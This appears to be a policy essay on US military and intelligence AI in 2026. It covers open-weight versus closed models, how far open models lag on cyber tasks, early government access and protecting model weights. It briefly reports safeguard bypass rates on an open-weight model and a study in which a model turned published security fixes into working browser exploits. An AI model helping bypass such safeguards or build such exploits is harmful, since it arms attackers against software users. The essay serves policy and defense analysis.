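Section 4(c) of NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military and intelligence AI, gave the Department of Defense, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships are to help protect the most advanced American AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks". They may involve sharing threat intelligence, testing defenses together, vetting staff, improving data center security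 and doing security research that companies cannot do alone. They may also include technical support like that given to defense industrial base partners.

The comparison with the defense industrial base probably makes the offer look less valuable than it is. The NSA gives defense contractors free services such as blocking connections to known malicious websites and scanning for exposed systems. These are very useful to a machine shop, but a leading AI company can already do these things itself. It cannot easily learn from public records that a job applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service, or which of its systems foreign hackers are discussing. Vetting and intelligence are therefore probably the most valuable parts of the offer.

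Everything in section 4(c) is voluntary, and companies may hesitate to let the NSA examine their systems. The government has also made cooperation with Anthropic awkward, because the Department of Defense still labels the company a supply chain risk. The September advisory named Claude among the main targets of distillation, and the department has good reason to keep China from stealing the model even if it distrusts Anthropic as a supplier.

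### Why defense users want open weights

The Department can run an open-weight model on a closed network, retrain it on military data, and keep using it after a dispute with the developer, because it holds the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists private hosting and tailoring to specific tasks among the benefits of open weights.

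This fits the two requirements NSPM-11 sets for military AI. Section 2(b) directs agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source" technology from large and small suppliers, and section 2(c) requires that no company be able to disable a system that troops depend on. An open-weight model on the Department's own computers meets the second requirement without negotiation. A closed model can meet it too, as Anthropic's Claude Gov seems to have done, but only if the developer agrees to provide a copy.

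The administration had encouraged such models earlier. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House left the choice between open and closed release to developers but told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. It reasoned that many businesses and governments have sensitive data they cannot send to a closed model's developer. It also wanted American open models to become standards abroad instead of Chinese ones. The recommended actions included giving startups and academics better access to computing power and helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. That would help small defense suppliers, although the plan did not mention them specifically in this passage.

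Support for open models has survived growing concern about cyberattacks. Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the summer of 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long supported open software.

The strongest open-weight model is Chinese, and defense customers may not accept it. The best American alternative is Amazon's Ergo, which came out on December 1, 2026 and has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights would need 1.1 terabytes of memory, but a standard server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has only 0.64 terabytes. Ergo therefore suits a prime contractor or the Department, but not a 20-person machine shop. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year. A shop that wants to keep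 its drawings in the building may therefore have to accept a model up to a year behind the frontier.

### Why nobody can withdraw an open model

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publishing a model cannot recall the copies or add better filters to them, and safeguards on open models are often weak to begin with. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested Zhipu's open-weight model for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts but did not work on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which is a reason for caution about this result, but there is similar evidence from the nonprofit SaferAI. It reported that the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's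 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Stronger refusals in a published model would help only against casual misuse, since users can remove them by retraining the model. To keep the model from helping with weapons, its developer has to make sure it lacks the ability, for instance by leaving the relevant papers out of its training data. Leaving material out is more practical for a narrow subject like virology than for finding software flaws, which is hard to separate from programming.

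### How long the wait is

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures grow by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. That figure is more relevant to defenders because it is how long the closed model was available before anyone could download an equivalent.

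The lag seems to be longer for cyber abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too late for either comparison. In AISI's December tests, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Its weights came out 148 days, or just under five months, after Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a few partners.

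The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. If so, Raschka's three-month estimate may understate the gap on unfamiliar work, such as a military's own engineering problems. All these estimates leave out the stronger models that companies have not released.

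### What a 30-day head start adds

Executive Order 14409 lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a powerful cyber model before trusted partners get it. Suppose that partners and the public then get it on the same day, that the developer's own safeguards keep attackers from using it, and that attackers have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. The government's head start is the 30 days plus the open-weight lag:

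| Open-weight lag | Lag in days | Government's head start with 30 days added | Share due to early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out (Raschka) | 64 | 94 days | 32% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3 (Raschka) | 93 | 123 days | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks (Barry) | about 183 to 213 | 213 to 243 days | 12% to 14% |

Early access is therefore worth more, in relative terms, when open models are close behind, but it determines whether a repair is ready in time only in some cases. If open models lag by 64 days, an 80-day repair would be ready in time only with early access. A 20-day repair would be ready without it, and a year-long repair would be late even with it.

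The calculation also assumes that the government gets the model 30 days sooner than it otherwise would, perhaps while the developer is still finishing its tests. If the developer instead holds back a finished model for 30 days, the result depends on how much open models rely on distillation, which is disputed. A Chinese developer working independently will publish on the same date regardless, so the government gains nothing against it and everyone else gets the American model 30 days later. A developer that needs the American model's answers to train its own has to wait too.

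The lag doesn't matter if the weights are stolen. If someone steals them on the tenth day of the government's access, the head start is ten days, not 94 or 213. If the theft happens during the developer's own testing, the attacker gets the model before defenders do. Because a theft can go unnoticed, officials might schedule repairs over several months that they don't have. Protecting the weights before release therefore matters more than adding another week or two to the early-access period.

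Security fixes can also give attackers information. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model worked backward from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker with an older open model may therefore be able to exploit a flaw that only a newer closed model could have found. Software makers can reduce this risk by shipping fixes as soon as they publish them. That is much easier for a browser than for an aircraft controller that needs certification, but the controller's maker can at least keep its code and fixes private.

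### Whether a few months are worth the cost

Tom Uren thinks the question is already settled for cyber. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), he agrees with the American and allied cybersecurity agencies that "the genie is out of the bottle" and that organizations need to prepare. He is right about abilities that open models already have, but less convincing about new ones, because closed models keep improving and an adversary that waits for open models will still get the next ability later.

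Mozilla used data from the evaluator METR to estimate how far open models trail closed ones, measured by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models lag by 4.4 months, which implies that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If the length doubled twice as fast for closed models and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about 3, so a constant lag matters more as progress speeds up. But Mozilla also found that open models are improving faster than closed ones on this measure, which would close the gap if it continued.

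The best evidence that defenders can use the time comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that it enabled participants to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which gave them a head start on attackers who did not yet have a similarly capable model. The figure does not measure how many of these vulnerabilities the participants repaired, or how many attackers would otherwise have found. The many disclosures in October 2026 have also strained the people who respond to attacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) takes this strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now trying to fix the internet's software.

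A delay helps less against biological weapons, because there is nothing to patch. Suppose an ability, once freely available, would lead to one disaster every ten years on average. Delaying it by five months would avoid about 0.04 disasters. That could still justify considerable expense if the disaster were large enough, but keeping the ability out of open models altogether would protect much more.

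Some restrictions burden users more than others. Guarding weights and catching bulk distillation are expensive for developers but affect few honest users, as long as developers don't secretly degrade answers. These measures are worth taking even if they delay adversaries by only two months. Giving a strong cyber model to major software makers first is also reasonable, because the public gets safer software in return. Keeping a model from every ordinary user for months, or from every foreigner as Commerce did in June, is a much greater burden and doesn't delay a patient adversary any longer than the other measures do.

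Elbaum proposes going further by placing Pentagon staff inside AI companies and giving the military exclusive access to breakthrough models before their public release. This could help only if the Department could use a new model quickly. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil, the Department's AI portal, more than six months after the Department announced it. If the Department ran six-month-old models, its staff would have models about as capable as Ergo and less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which a foreign military can download. Installing new models three months sooner would improve the Department's relative position about as much as setting its adversaries back three months, and it would not require withholding the models from anyone else.
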